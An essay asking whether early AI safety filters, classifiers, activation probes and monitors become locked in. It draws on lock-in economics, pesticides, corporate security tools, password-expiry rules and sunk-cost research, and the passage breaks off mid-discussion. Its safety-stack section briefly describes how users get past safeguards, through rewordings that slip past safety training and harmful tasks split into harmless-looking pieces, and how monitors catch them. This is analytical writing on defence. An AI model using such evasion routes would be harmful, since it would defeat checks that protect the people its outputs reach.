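# Lock-in to early AI safety tools: whether filters, classifiers and monitors delay better defences

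## What it means for a safety tool to be locked in

Lock-in means that people stay with a technology because of their earlier investment in it, even though a better one is available and worth the expense and effort of switching. Economists began using the idea in the 1980s to explain why some old standards, such as the typewriter keyboard layout or the width of railway track, remain in use after the reasons for choosing them no longer apply. Lock-in is a special case of path dependence, in which earlier choices affect which later choices are easy or possible to make. Almost anything durable is path dependent to some degree, usually without harm, whereas lock-in implies that somebody is making an avoidable mistake.

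Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, surround them with filters, classifiers and monitors. They built many of these for models much weaker than the ones they now run. Developers usually specify such guardrails before a product goes live and change them little afterwards, according to *LiSA* (2026), a paper on guardrails that learn from users' reports. As models and their uses change, it becomes increasingly hard to keep the guardrails matched to the real risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A tool can therefore easily fall behind, but it is much harder to establish whether earlier investment is what keeps it in place.

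### One request through the safety stack

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for working instructions to break into a company's payroll server. The safeguards around the model make up its safety stack, and five of them can apply to this request.

Safety training acts first, because developers finish it before the user types anything. It changes the model's own behaviour, so that the model usually refuses requests of this kind. The training sets the default for every request, but Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Security Modules* that a business that wants its own restriction has to train the model further. Determined users also still find wordings that get through. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind give this as their reason for adding any other defence in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

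An input classifier is a separate trained model that scores the request for a given kind of harm. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the request. An output classifier does the same with the model's answer. Both are filters, as are much cruder devices such as a list of banned words. Because these classifiers sit outside the main model, engineers can update them without changing it, which ought to make them easy to replace. Zhang and colleagues describe their weakness as having only the text to work from, and an output classifier can score a response only after the model has written it.

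An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, instead of the text itself. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, whereas checking every exchange with a second model of similar ability could double that cost. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and got their best results from a cascade with two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as harmful, and sends only the rest to a larger language model for a verdict. One such cascade made fewer errors than the larger model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the new designs that fixed this did little to stop attackers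 who kept adapting.

The last tool is the monitor, which watches what a model does or writes and raises an alarm, but doesn't necessarily block anything. A user might split the break-in into a dozen harmless-looking coding tasks, each of which passes every filter. A monitor could still alert a human reviewer if it covers the whole conversation or the chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts).

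All of these safeguards can also produce false positives, which are harmless requests that they flag or block. For example, a security engineer testing her own employer's payroll server might be blocked because she typed nearly the same words as the thief. A better tool therefore has to catch more attacks without costing too much money or annoying too many customers.

### How a technology gets stuck: Arthur's model

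The standard account of how one technology shuts out another is economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It models two technologies, A and B, that each improve as more people adopt them. In the basic version, adopters arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B.

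Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* illustrates the model with small numbers. At the start, an R-type person gets a benefit of 10 from technology A and 8 from technology B, while an S-type person gets 8 from A and 10 from B. Every ten previous adopters of a technology add 1 to the benefit it gives the next adopter of either type.

At first, everyone follows their own taste. Suppose 70 people have adopted A and 55 have adopted B when an S-type arrives. A would be worth 8 + 7 = 15 to her and B would be worth 10 + 5.5 = 15.5, so she picks B. But if a run of R-types has brought the count to 80 to 59, A is worth 16 to an S-type and B is worth 15.9, so she picks A. Every later S-type does the same and R-types keep choosing A, so the gap widens with each adoption and nobody chooses B again.

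The market tips when one technology's lead exceeds 20, which is the initial preference (2) divided by the gain from each earlier adopter (0.1). Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. One side is certain to get 21 ahead eventually, and on average this takes 441 arrivals. One technology is therefore sure to take the whole market, and which one depends on the order in which people arrive.

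In that version no great harm results, because neither technology is better for everybody. Arthur's second version is more worrying. All adopters are now alike, and A is worth 10 to the first of them while B is worth 4. A's value rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it, and B's rises by 3. The first person takes A, which makes A slightly more valuable, so the second person takes it too, and so does everyone after that. Once ninety people have adopted A, it is worth 19, but B would be worth 31 if they had adopted it instead.

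Filters resemble this in one respect. Each year of use gives a company more labelled examples, better-tuned thresholds and staff who know the tool's quirks, while a newly built rival starts with none of these. The closest match, though, is a pattern that Arthur described in words in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He wrote that it was the most common pattern in the real world, but that none of his illustrative models fit it. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the day. By the time conditions change, users and the surrounding machinery have adapted to it, and better alternatives cannot get started. His examples include FORTRAN, a programming language of the 1950s. A filter designed for a weak model and still running in front of a strong one would fit the same pattern.

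### The objection: is anybody making a mistake?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued that stories like this prove much less than they seem to. In the second version of the model, adopters who can see the payoffs can also see that B will be worth more once enough people have joined, and that everybody else can see this too, so they choose B. If the adopters cannot see this but the owner of B can, the owner can profit by selling B below cost to the first few dozen customers and then raising the price. A can win wrongly only if somebody knows that B is better and nobody can act on it. Liebowitz and Margolis thought this would seldom happen.

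They sorted path dependence into three degrees, using the contest between VHS and Beta, two incompatible formats for home video recorders in the 1970s:

- First degree: an early choice lasts, and does no harm. If the two formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was arbitrary and cost nobody anything.
- Second degree: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known. If Beta later proved better in ways that no buyer could have foreseen, people may regret VHS, yet they made no error.
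- Third degree: the choice is bad and avoidable. Either people had enough information at the time to choose better, or they know today that changing would be worth the cost, and still they do not change.

They did not believe Beta was better, and argued that VHS won because its larger cassette allowed the longer recordings buyers wanted. Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. They see nothing wrong with an outcome that would cost more to fix than the fix is worth.

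Defenders of the theory replied that this misses the point. Puffert observes that the cases they cite typically involve people who could not foresee the payoffs, as is normal with any new product. Puffert also notes that Arthur and his ally Paul David used "lock-in" to mean an outcome that has become stable, good or bad, rather than an error that somebody could easily fix. The disagreement is partly about words, but the stricter sense, which covers only avoidable mistakes, is more useful for judging safety tools because those are the only mistakes a safety team or a regulator can do something about.

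However, such mistakes may be more likely here than in the market for video recorders, because the correction that Liebowitz and Margolis relied on works through profit. A later paper, *Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1998), found no empirical support for claims of lock-in to inferior options in private markets, but noted that less is known about settings outside the market. A company's choice of its own internal filter is partly such a setting. If a better filter would prevent harm to strangers, no investor can capture that benefit and sell it to the company.

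### An invented company and its filter

A worked example shows the difference between good sense and lock-in. An imaginary company has spent $8 million building a filter for its chatbot, and a better one is now available. The company expects to replace its whole system in three years, so whichever filter it picks has to last until then.

| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost per year | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |
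| Expected harm per year | $3.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Total per year | $4.0 million | $2.5 million |
| One-off cost of switching | none | $6.0 million |
| Already spent | $8.0 million | none |

Expected harm is the chance of an incident multiplied by the damage. Here an incident would cause $50 million in damage, and the chance of one each year is 6% under the old filter and 2% under the new one. The switching cost is what it will cost from now on to build and test the new filter, retrain staff, and gather fresh evidence that the system is safe.

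The rule is to switch if the yearly saving, multiplied by the years of use, exceeds the switching cost. The new filter saves $1.5 million a year, or $4.5 million over three years, but switching costs $6 million, so the company should keep the old filter even though everyone agrees it is worse. Liebowitz and Margolis give the same rule for factories. A firm keeps using inferior machinery as long as running it costs less than the full cost of the new kind, and they count this as harmless first-degree path dependence.

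Now suppose that switching costs only $2 million, so the company would come out $2.5 million ahead by changing. If its managers refuse because they have already put $8 million into the old filter, that is lock-in. The $8 million is a sunk cost, money that no later choice can recover, so it should not affect the decision, though experiments suggest that people often let sunk costs influence them.

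In a more realistic case, models improve. Switching again costs $6 million, but stronger models raise the expected harm under the old filter from $3 million in the first year to $5 million in the second and $7 million in the third, while the new filter holds it at $1 million a year. Over three years the old filter costs 4 + 6 + 8 = $18 million. The new one costs $7.5 million plus the $6 million switching cost, or $13.5 million, so the company should switch at once.

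If nobody could have foreseen that rise, keeping the old filter for the first year was bad luck, a case of second-degree path dependence. By the start of the second year the figures are known, and switching is still cheaper over the remaining two years, at $11 million against $14 million. If the company keeps the old filter because of its $8 million, it makes a third-degree error. By the start of the third year, one more year with the old filter costs $8 million and switching costs $8.5 million, so the managers can truthfully say that changing is not worth it. Liebowitz and Margolis still count the error as third-degree if a feasible improvement existed at some time in the past, even if none exists today. So one has to ask whether a company passed up a better time to switch, as well as whether it is right to keep an old tool now.

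Real cases are messier in three ways. First, the harm figures are guesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI is limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Managers can usually find an estimate that supports what they want to do, whether that is keeping the old filter or buying the new one.

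It also matters who suffers the harm. Suppose nine tenths of it falls on outsiders and the company counts only its own tenth. The old filter then costs the company $1.3 million a year and the new one $1.6 million, so it keeps the old filter even if switching is free. That is bad for the public, but it is not lock-in, because a company with no old filter would make the same choice.

The switching cost also depends partly on earlier engineering decisions. Today each detector that uses a model's activations has its own software for matching a signal to the right user, applying the rules and holding back the answer, so adopting a better detector means rebuilding all of it. Zhang and colleagues built a shared layer that does these jobs for any detector, and it kept working when they swapped a set of probes for a different kind of detector. On a small open model, the probes cut the success rate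 of attacks in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, from 39.4% to 3.3%, while wrongful refusals in a separate test rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. The layer is a research prototype that handles only single requests, not long conversations. But a company that built its system this way would face something closer to the $2 million switch than the $6 million one.

### Farmers, pests and pesticides

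Unlike keyboards and railway tracks, safety filters face opponents who adapt, as pesticides do. By the mid-1990s many major pests had developed resistance to chemical sprays, according to the US National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* (1996). Most farmers kept spraying even though an alternative, integrated pest management, had been known for decades. It relies on crop rotation and the pests' natural enemies, and it tolerates some damage where control would cost more than the loss.

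Cowan and Gunby (1996), in *Sprayed to Death*, explained this with Arthur's theory. Wolff and Recke (2000), in *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management*, set out the argument and apply it to tomato growers in Ghana. Research spending on chemicals had been about five times that on biological control, so chemicals were much further developed. Integrated pest management takes skill and local knowledge, and a farmer may earn less at first while learning it. Few farmers knew how much they would earn from it, and lenders were reluctant to lend for anything except pesticide. The worst problem is that spray drifting from neighbouring farms kills the helpful insects, so a farmer who switches alone may fail even if the switch would succeed across a whole district.

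As pests became resistant, farmers sprayed more, which killed more of the pests' natural enemies and made farmers more dependent on spraying. Bakker, Van der Werf and colleagues (2020), in *Neonicotinoids in global agriculture*, traced this "pesticide treadmill" through five historical cases, including cotton in Texas. They found that farmers escaped it after a crisis, and that this required a change of policy as well as other methods of pest control. Indonesia, for instance, ended its pesticide subsidies and ran field schools for rice farmers. Pesticide use has still risen worldwide.

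The parallel with AI is imperfect. Neighbours' spraying is perhaps the strongest force in the farming case, but it has no obvious counterpart in AI, because a company can replace its classifier without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Learning and uncertainty apply to AI much better.

### Four questions for every case

To call a safety tool locked in, one needs a yes to each of these:

1. Was a better method available, and did the people in charge know of it?
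2. Did they adopt it late, or not at all?
3. Was earlier investment the reason?
4. Did protection suffer?

Even the pesticide case does not fully meet the test for lock-in. Farmers were plainly late to adopt integrated pest management, and crop protection suffered, at least in Ghana, where tomato growers were spending up to $500 a hectare on pesticides while their yields fell. But Wolff and Recke assume that integrated pest management is the better technology for society, and cite other studies for the evidence. They also acknowledge explanations for the late adoption that are unrelated to past investment. Farmers do not pay for the damage their spraying does to others, and chemical companies advertise heavily, while crop rotation has no sellers to promote it.

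With AI safeguards, three explanations often compete with lock-in. One is neglect, where nobody compared the old tool with the new one because nobody was paying attention. A typical sign is a coverage gap, where a working safeguard exists but no one has switched it on or extended it. Neglect can do as much damage as lock-in, but the remedy is different because nobody is attached to the old tool.

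A tool may also stay in use because there is no usable substitute. A better method in a research paper may be too slow or too costly for a product with millions of users, or it may annoy too many of them. Failures on long prompts, like those Kramár and colleagues found, would have been a good reason to hold back an early probe.

The old tool may also still be the best one, or be worth keeping alongside its successor, for instance because it catches things the new one misses. Safety engineers add layers more often than they replace them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), all current techniques for managing AI risk are flawed, but layering them can give much stronger protection. In the Gemini cascade, a probe that needs less compute took over the easy cases, and the language-model classifier still handles the doubtful ones.

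Earlier investment is the hardest of the four to prove, since companies rarely write down that they kept a tool because they had paid for it. Comparing companies can help. If past spending keeps an old filter in use, a young company without a filter should adopt the better method sooner than an established one, even when both face the same risks and know the same research. If both adopt it at the same pace, the cause is probably something else.

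## Corporate security: tools that pile up and password rules that outlived their evidence

Companies were buying security software long before anyone offered a chatbot, so corporate security gives a longer record of what firms do with an old defence when a newer one arrives. They add security products much faster than they retire them. Many also kept making staff change their passwords every few months, years after researchers found that this did little good.

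### Eighty-three products from 29 vendors

In 2025 the IBM Institute for Business Value and Palo Alto Networks, a security software company, published *Capturing the cybersecurity dividend*, a survey of 1,000 security executives in 21 industries and 18 countries. Their organisations used an average of 83 security products from 29 vendors. Just over half of the executives called complexity the biggest obstacle to their security operations. The average guess was that complexity cost an organisation more than 5% of its annual revenue.

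Some of these organisations had moved much of their security onto a platform, meaning a set of products from one supplier that share data and controls. On average, they detected incidents 72 days sooner than the others and contained them 84 days sooner. They also reported an average return on investment of 101%, compared with 28% for the others.

For these comparisons, the researchers asked each executive to rate their own organisation on four scales: how central consolidation was to its strategy, how far it had consolidated its tools, how well it found and removed outdated ones, and how far it had adopted platforms. They averaged the four ratings into an index and split the organisations into quarters by score.

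This is only a correlation. A well-funded and well-run security department probably tidies up its tools and also catches intruders quickly, but the first need not cause the second. Each executive also supplied both the ratings and the results, so an optimist would inflate both. Among executives whose organisations had adopted platforms, 96% said security was a source of value, against 8% of the rest. Such a wide gap suggests that the index partly measures how pleased executives are with their own departments. The researchers did find the pattern within single industries (the leading adopters in banking beat non-adopters by 57% on the time taken to identify and contain a breach, and those in manufacturing by 32%), so differences between industries cannot fully explain it, though differences in budgets and competence still could.

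The index also lumps together having fewer tools, clearing out old ones, and buying a platform, which a buyer would want to separate. Palo Alto Networks sells only the last of these. CFO Dive, a trade publication, reports that IBM's institute ran the survey with the research firm Oxford Economics, but Palo Alto Networks was a partner in the work, and its president co-signed a foreword urging readers to consolidate.

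Other counts differ widely. Palo Alto Networks itself has put the average at 130 products, while other estimates range from 70 to 90, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity tool sprawl is out of control*. One likely reason is that there is no agreed definition of a product, so a suite with ten modules can count as one tool or ten. Large firms also own more tools than small ones, so the average depends on which firms a survey covers. Executives may also not know how many tools their companies have. Kurt Manske, who advises companies on security at Cherry Bekaert, told SiliconANGLE that many lack a full inventory of their IT assets.

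Unused software makes the count even harder to interpret. Richard Watson, who leads cybersecurity consulting at EY, said that companies use only 10% to 20% of the security technology they have. If that applied to whole products, a firm with 83 would be running about 8 to 17. The figure of 83 is therefore good evidence only that large firms own a lot of security tools, and the drop from 130 to 83 doesn't show that they have started to get rid of them.

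### Too many alarms

The usual complaint about owning so many tools is that each raises its own alarms and staff can't investigate them all. An invented example shows how this could make a company less safe. One tool flags 90% of break-ins and raises 100 false alarms a day. The security team can check about 100 alarms a day, so it catches about 90% of break-ins.

The company then buys a second tool that is just as good and makes its mistakes independently. At least one of the two now flags 99% of break-ins, but there are 200 false alarms a day and the team can check only half of them. If the team picks alarms at random, it has a 75% chance of checking at least one alarm for each of the 81% of break-ins that both tools flag, and a 50% chance for each of the 18% that only one flags. The team therefore catches about 70% of break-ins, fewer than before the purchase.

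Software that matches the two sets of alarms and lists those that both tools raised first would bring the team back to 90%, which is the best argument for a platform. But the company gets the full 99% only if it also pays for enough people to check every alarm.

Executives' opinions are consistent with this. In the IBM survey, 74% agreed that their security staff were overworked. Four in five executives at companies without a platform said their staff could not deal effectively with the number of threats and attacks, compared with one in five at companies with a platform. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, says in ITPro's *Tool sprawl* that security teams spend much of their time managing dashboards and reconciling overlapping alerts instead of dealing with real threats. These are all opinions, and to measure how much protection companies lose this way, someone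 would have to count the alarms and the attacks that staff missed because of them.

### Why firms rarely remove a tool

Curran describes a company buying one security tool to meet a compliance requirement, another after a breach, and a third because a salesperson was convincing. Others arrive through mergers, or because separate teams each chose their own. Watson adds that middle managers make too many emergency purchases without knowing what the rest of the company already has. In a survey by Enterprise Technology Research, a firm that polls technology buyers, 51% of respondents expected to use more security vendors over the next 12 months and only 9% expected to use fewer.

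Companies face little pressure to remove old security tools. An auditor working through a compliance list checks that a control exists, and has no reason to object to a redundant one. If a customer's contract requires a particular control, the company has to renegotiate before dropping it. When teams buy tools separately, nobody is sure who still depends on which, and the person who knew may have left. The research firm Gartner predicted that nearly half of security leaders would change jobs within two years.

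Keeping a tool is also the safest way for a manager to avoid blame, whether or not the tool does anything. A manager who removes a redundant tool saves some money, and few people notice. But if a break-in follows, even one that the tool would have missed, everybody knows whose decision it was to remove it.

Security controls also accumulate for a logical reason, which Herley (2016) set out in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*. Breaking into a system shows that it is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. To refute the claim that a company needs a certain control to be safe, one would have to show that some company is safe without it. Nobody can do so, because a year without a break-in might be luck, or an intruder might still be hidden. A new attack can therefore justify adding a control, but no evidence of the same kind can justify removing one, so the list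 of supposedly necessary controls only grows.

The security expert Bruce Schneier accepted most of this in his newsletter Schneier on Security (2016), and agreed that it is easier to demand that airline passengers take off their shoes than to argue that they needn't. But he thought Herley had overstated the case, because analysts can estimate and compare the costs and benefits of each measure, though this is difficult and often more of an art than a science. Schneier seems right. A company doesn't need proof that it would be safe without a tool, only a reasonable estimate that the same money would do more good elsewhere. Herley's argument explains why that estimate is so easy to dispute, and why a cautious manager might not bother to make it.

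### Is a pile of tools a form of lock-in?

A firm that bought every new security product and never retired an old one would have clutter but not lock-in. It would pay licence fees and spend staff time on the old tools, but they wouldn't stop it from adopting each better method as soon as it appeared.

With lock-in, the firm would instead put off buying the better tool, or buy it and leave it unused because staff preferred the one they knew. Olivia Rose, a former chief information security officer, says unused purchases are common, but she attributes them to products that fit badly with existing systems, overlap with other tools, or take too much work to set up. Those are mostly switching costs, and they can be good reasons not to use a product, although they make the decision to buy it hard to explain.

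An accumulation of old tools can still delay the adoption of better ones. In the IBM survey, 80% of executives said they were under pressure to cut the cost of security. A department that spends money renewing old licences and time handling the old tools' alarms has less of both left to buy and install new ones. This kind of delay is plausible, but the survey did not measure it.

Some of the overlap is deliberate. In the example above, the second tool raised the share of break-ins flagged by at least one tool from 90% to 99%, which would benefit a company with enough staff. Dave Vellante, an analyst at theCUBE Research, concluded from the Enterprise Technology Research poll that buyers think security is too important for a merely adequate product and still value layers of defence. Layers help as long as the tools make different mistakes. Two scanners that rely on the same list of known threats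 will miss the same attacks, so the second mostly adds more alarms.

Consolidating has its own risk because it usually means depending on one vendor. CFO Dive reports that in 2024 Palo Alto Networks offered deferred payments and other incentives to customers who moved their business onto its platforms. This resembles the market remedy Liebowitz and Margolis expected, in which the owner of a better technology helps pay for customers to switch. But it could also create new lock-in. A company that relies on one supplier for the work of dozens of products can leave only by replacing them all, and the supplier knows this when it sets prices.

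IBM and Palo Alto Networks advise buyers to choose a platform that is modular and at least as secure as the separate products it replaces. These conditions are sensible if buyers can verify them. Matt Middleton-Leal of Qualys, another security vendor, told ITPro that covering everything with one platform is "not realistic".

Judged by the four questions, tool sprawl is a weak case of lock-in. A better arrangement may exist, but the main evidence for it comes from a company that sells it. Firms buy new products quickly and are slow only to drop old ones. Compliance, blame, mergers and divided responsibility can explain that slowness without assuming that firms keep products because they've already paid for them, though such behaviour is common in other settings. Tool sprawl may weaken protection, and the effect would be large if the 72 days reflected cause and effect, but the survey can't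 establish that.

### How companies came to make everyone change passwords

Forced password changes are a better test of lock-in. They are a single rule, researchers have measured how well it works, and a company can drop it by changing a setting.

*Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) summarises two good arguments that once supported making passwords expire. If a thief stole a list of passwords, many would probably be out of date before he could use them. An attacker who tried every possible combination would need more time than the password lasted. Many people saw 90 days as a fair compromise between safety and annoyance. Mandatory password changes go back at least to a 1985 US Department of Defense guideline.

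It spread further after 2003, when Bill Burr of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote an appendix on password strength that many companies and government agencies copied. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, reports that the appendix recommended mixed character types and a new password every 90 days. Burr, by then 72, had told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Much of what I did I now regret."

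The appendix mostly gives a method for working out how many guesses a password can withstand, and it contains no 90-day rule. In one example, the system locks an account for 24 hours after six wrong guesses, and users change their passwords every two years. An attacker gets 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 guesses before the password changes, while the method allows about 65,000 for a password of that strength. At 2,190 guesses a year, the same password could have stayed in use for almost 30 years. Burr and his co-authors also warned that they had little data on the passwords people actually choose. Companies that cited NIST for a 90-day limit were following a stricter rule than the appendix supported.

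Doubts appeared inside NIST within a few years. Scarfone and Souppaya (2009), in *Guide to Enterprise Password Management*, a draft for public comment, wrote that expiry helped in some cases and did nothing in others. For example, if an attacker has planted software that records keystrokes, it will capture the new password too. They added that people who must invent new passwords for dozens of accounts tend to choose weak ones and reuse them. They advised organisations to weigh security against convenience, but did not tell them to stop requiring password changes. NIST never finished the guide and withdrew the draft in April 2016.

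### What the 2010 study measured

*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) was the first study to measure whether a forced password change shuts out an attacker who already knows the old password. It was conducted at the University of North Carolina, which made its staff, students and hospital employees choose a new password every three months.

The university gave the researchers 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts used between 2004 and 2009. Each account had between 4 and 15 passwords, in date order. They unscrambled 31,075 of the passwords, which gave them 7,752 accounts with at least one known password that the user had later replaced.

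They then tried to guess a later password by making small edits to the earlier one. A user might have changed "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2", or moved a block of characters to turn "$steve27" into "27$steve". The researchers listed 534 such edits and tried them singly and in sequences of up to three, which gives about 153 million possibilities. Their program learned from four fifths of the accounts which edits people used most, and tried those first on the remaining fifth.

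The researchers found the later password in 41% of accounts, and each success took less than three seconds on average. This attack requires unlimited guesses, which an attacker has if, for instance, he has already copied an encrypted file. A login page usually locks after a few wrong attempts, so the researchers also tested a short list of the 50 most successful edits, which got them into 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average. Among users who had relied on such edits before, the unlimited attack succeeded against 63%.

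The sample leans towards weak passwords because the researchers could use only accounts in which they had already cracked at least one password. But even if the attack had failed on every account they left out, it would still have succeeded on about 31% of all 10,374. Strong passwords didn't protect people much, since the attack succeeded 40% of the time in the fifth of accounts with the strongest passwords.

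In the other 59% of accounts, the forced change did defeat this attack, so the rule gave some protection against an intruder who relied on an old password. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter had no comparable data from a system without forced changes, so they could not check the common complaint that such rules make people choose worse passwords to begin with. They concluded that it might be right to abolish expiry, perhaps while requiring a much longer password.

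### The reversal

Official advice took years to catch up with the evidence. Britain published guidance in 2015 that NIST's later rewrite largely followed, according to Bentham's Gaze, a University College London blog. In January 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission was still telling the public to change passwords often, in a message that TechSpot reproduces.

NIST reversed its position in June 2017. Its new guideline said that organisations should not require periodic password changes, but must force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. NIST explained in its FAQ that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them, and then make predictable edits such as increasing a number. The 2010 study had exploited this habit. Paul Grassi, one of the guideline's main authors, said that NIST had reviewed a lot of research and found that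 expiry "did little for security" while harming users' experience (Strom, 2017). Microsoft made a similar change in 2019 (Sullivan, 2019).

The next revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments. In July 2025, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) replaced "should not" with "shall not", which turned the advice into a prohibition for anyone who follows the guideline. It also requires passwords to have at least 15 characters if nothing else protects the account, and systems to check each new password against a list of common and stolen ones. It bans rules about mixing character types, which Burr had also regretted.

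So NIST advised against the rule seven years after the measurement, and forbade it eight years after that. Some of that delay is reasonable, since one study at one university is weak grounds for changing a national guideline, but the delay after 2017 is harder to explain.

### How the rule survived

NIST's guideline is voluntary for private companies, but other rules they faced were less so. In May 2019, *On Password Expiration*, by the GitHub user m33x (2019), listed NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and academic researchers as opposed to forced password changes. It listed Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, as still in favour. Businesses agree to PCI DSS in their contracts for taking card payments. A retailer that followed NIST's advice could therefore have broken the card standard.

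Many German companies kept forcing regular password changes after the national information security authority, the BSI, stopped recommending them. In 2019 the BSI still advised changing passwords at suitable intervals, and of 83 people in charge of logins at companies, only two told researchers explicitly that they did not force regular changes. The BSI dropped the recommendation at the start of 2020. Gerlitz and colleagues surveyed German companies eight months, two years and three years later. The share with forced changes fell significantly, but in 2023 it was still 45% of the 80 companies in the last survey. The researchers recruited participants through the BSI's own newsletter, so these companies probably follow security advice more closely than most, and the share across all German companies may well be higher.

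Audits should have sped up adoption of the BSI's revised password rules. A company can use the BSI's handbook to obtain a certificate under ISO 27001, an international security standard. The certificate lasts three years, with an audit every year, so Gerlitz and colleagues reasoned that a change in the handbook should reach companies within three years. But the handbook only says that companies should avoid password changes based on time alone, and an auditor has little reason to mark a company down for still requiring them as an extra precaution.

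Some participants kept the rule because they still believed it made accounts safer. Others said a stakeholder still demanded it. A third group lacked other ways to detect stolen passwords, such as noticing that one person has logged in from two places at once. The BSI allows companies in that position to consider regular password changes, so part of the 45% was following current advice.

Ignorance also played some part. ISACA's *NIST's New Password Rule Book* explained the new guidelines to its members, many of whom are auditors, in 2019. Yet in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment to NIST from September 2024, Hickford wrote that many security professionals he had worked with still thought NIST recommended password expiry. This is one man's experience, but it fits what Gerlitz and colleagues report about other outdated methods. Researchers showed in 2008 that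 MD5, a method of scrambling stored passwords, was broken, but around 30% of the password collections that hackers stole in 2021 and 2022 still used it. Audits and contracts were probably not keeping MD5 in use, so its survival looks like neglect.

HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, spread much more successfully. In 2015 about 32% of the pages that Firefox users visited supported it, and by 2022 nearly 80% of web servers did. Between those years, Let's Encrypt began giving away the certificates that websites need for HTTPS. The two figures measure slightly different things, but adoption clearly sped up once switching became cheap. Dropping password expiry cost even less, at least for a company that could already detect stolen passwords in other ways, yet it happened more slowly. One difference is that HTTPS adds a protection while dropping expiry removes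 one, so Herley's argument applies only to dropping expiry.

### Were password rules locked in?

The answer to the first of the four questions is yes, at least from 2017 in the United States and 2020 in Germany. By then, official guidance told companies they could check passwords against lists of stolen ones, watch for suspicious logins, or ask for a second proof of identity. The evidence existed earlier, but companies that followed their national authority had a fair excuse for keeping the old password rule. The answer to the second question is also yes, since nearly half of a security-minded group of German companies still had the rule after three years, although some of them had no working substitute.

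Earlier investment is a less obvious cause here. Nobody had spent millions on a password expiry setting, as the invented company had on its $8 million filter. But over the years people had written the rule into standards, contracts and audit checklists, and had come to believe that it worked. Each of these was an investment of a sort, and each gave an individual company a reason to comply even if its own experts disagreed. Such a company is more like the farmers who could get loans only for pesticide than a manager who can't give up a costly purchase. It could be acting sensibly by keeping the rule while the standards body behind the rule was making the mistake. That possibility matters for AI safety rules that name a particular tool.

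As for harm, the rule gave less protection than companies believed, wasted a lot of time, and probably encouraged weak passwords, though the 2010 study could not test whether it did. It may also have drawn attention away from better checks. But nobody has shown how many break-ins it caused, and it did stop some attackers. Password expiry fits the definition of lock-in fairly well on the first two questions and only partly on the others.

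NIST's 2025 change of wording from "should not" to "shall not" may do more to end the practice than the evidence did. Managers who dropped the rule under the old wording took a personal risk, but now those who keep it have to justify doing so to any auditor who follows NIST.

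## Sunk costs and why organisations keep failing projects

A safety filter can cost millions to build, so companies might keep one simply because of what they spent on it. Psychologists call this the sunk cost effect, where people are more likely to continue with something once they have put money, time or effort into it. Responding to a plainly failing project by putting more into it is usually called escalation of commitment. Both ideas are popular, but some of the classic experiments are weaker than their reputation suggests, and the most famous one has not held up well when other researchers repeated it.

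### A printing press, an unfinished plane and a theatre

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 on either a new press or delivery trucks. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offered to sell them a computerised press for $10,000. It was 50% faster than their current press, at about half the cost, but they could not sell the press they had. Of the students who had bought trucks, 15 of 64 (23%) turned the offer down, compared with 38 of 81 (47%) of those who had just bought a press. Some in the second group explained that they already had a good, expensive new press.

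Of these experiments, this one is closest to a company deciding whether to replace a filter. One weakness is that the $200,000 press had already doubled the owner's printing speed, so some students may have thought the company had little use for more. Arkes and Blumer got the same result after equalising the machines' absolute speeds, but that does not settle how much speed the owner needed.

In their best-known scenario, a company's $10 million research project to build a plane that radar cannot detect is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a faster and far more economical plane. When asked whether to spend the last 10% of the money, 41 of 48 students (85%) said yes. Among students told that nothing had been spent yet, only 10 of 60 (17%) would spend $1 million to start such a plane. Students told that the project was under way also rated the plane's chance of financial success higher,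 at 41 out of 100 compared with 34.

Arkes and Blumer realised that a $1 million plane might sound shoddy, so they asked again with a price of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But this made the remaining cost ten times higher. Someone who ignores sunk costs could sensibly pay $1 million to finish a $10 million plane and refuse to pay $10 million to build the same plane from scratch. Conlon and Garland (1993) and others later varied the money spent and nearness to completion separately. Nearness to completion strongly affected whether people continued, but the money already spent had no effect.

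In the theatre experiment, Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned the first 60 people who bought season tickets at Ohio University's theatre to pay the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. They excluded six people who had bought as couples and counted the tickets that the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Because the prices were assigned at random, the full-price buyers had no reason to expect to enjoy the plays more than the others did.

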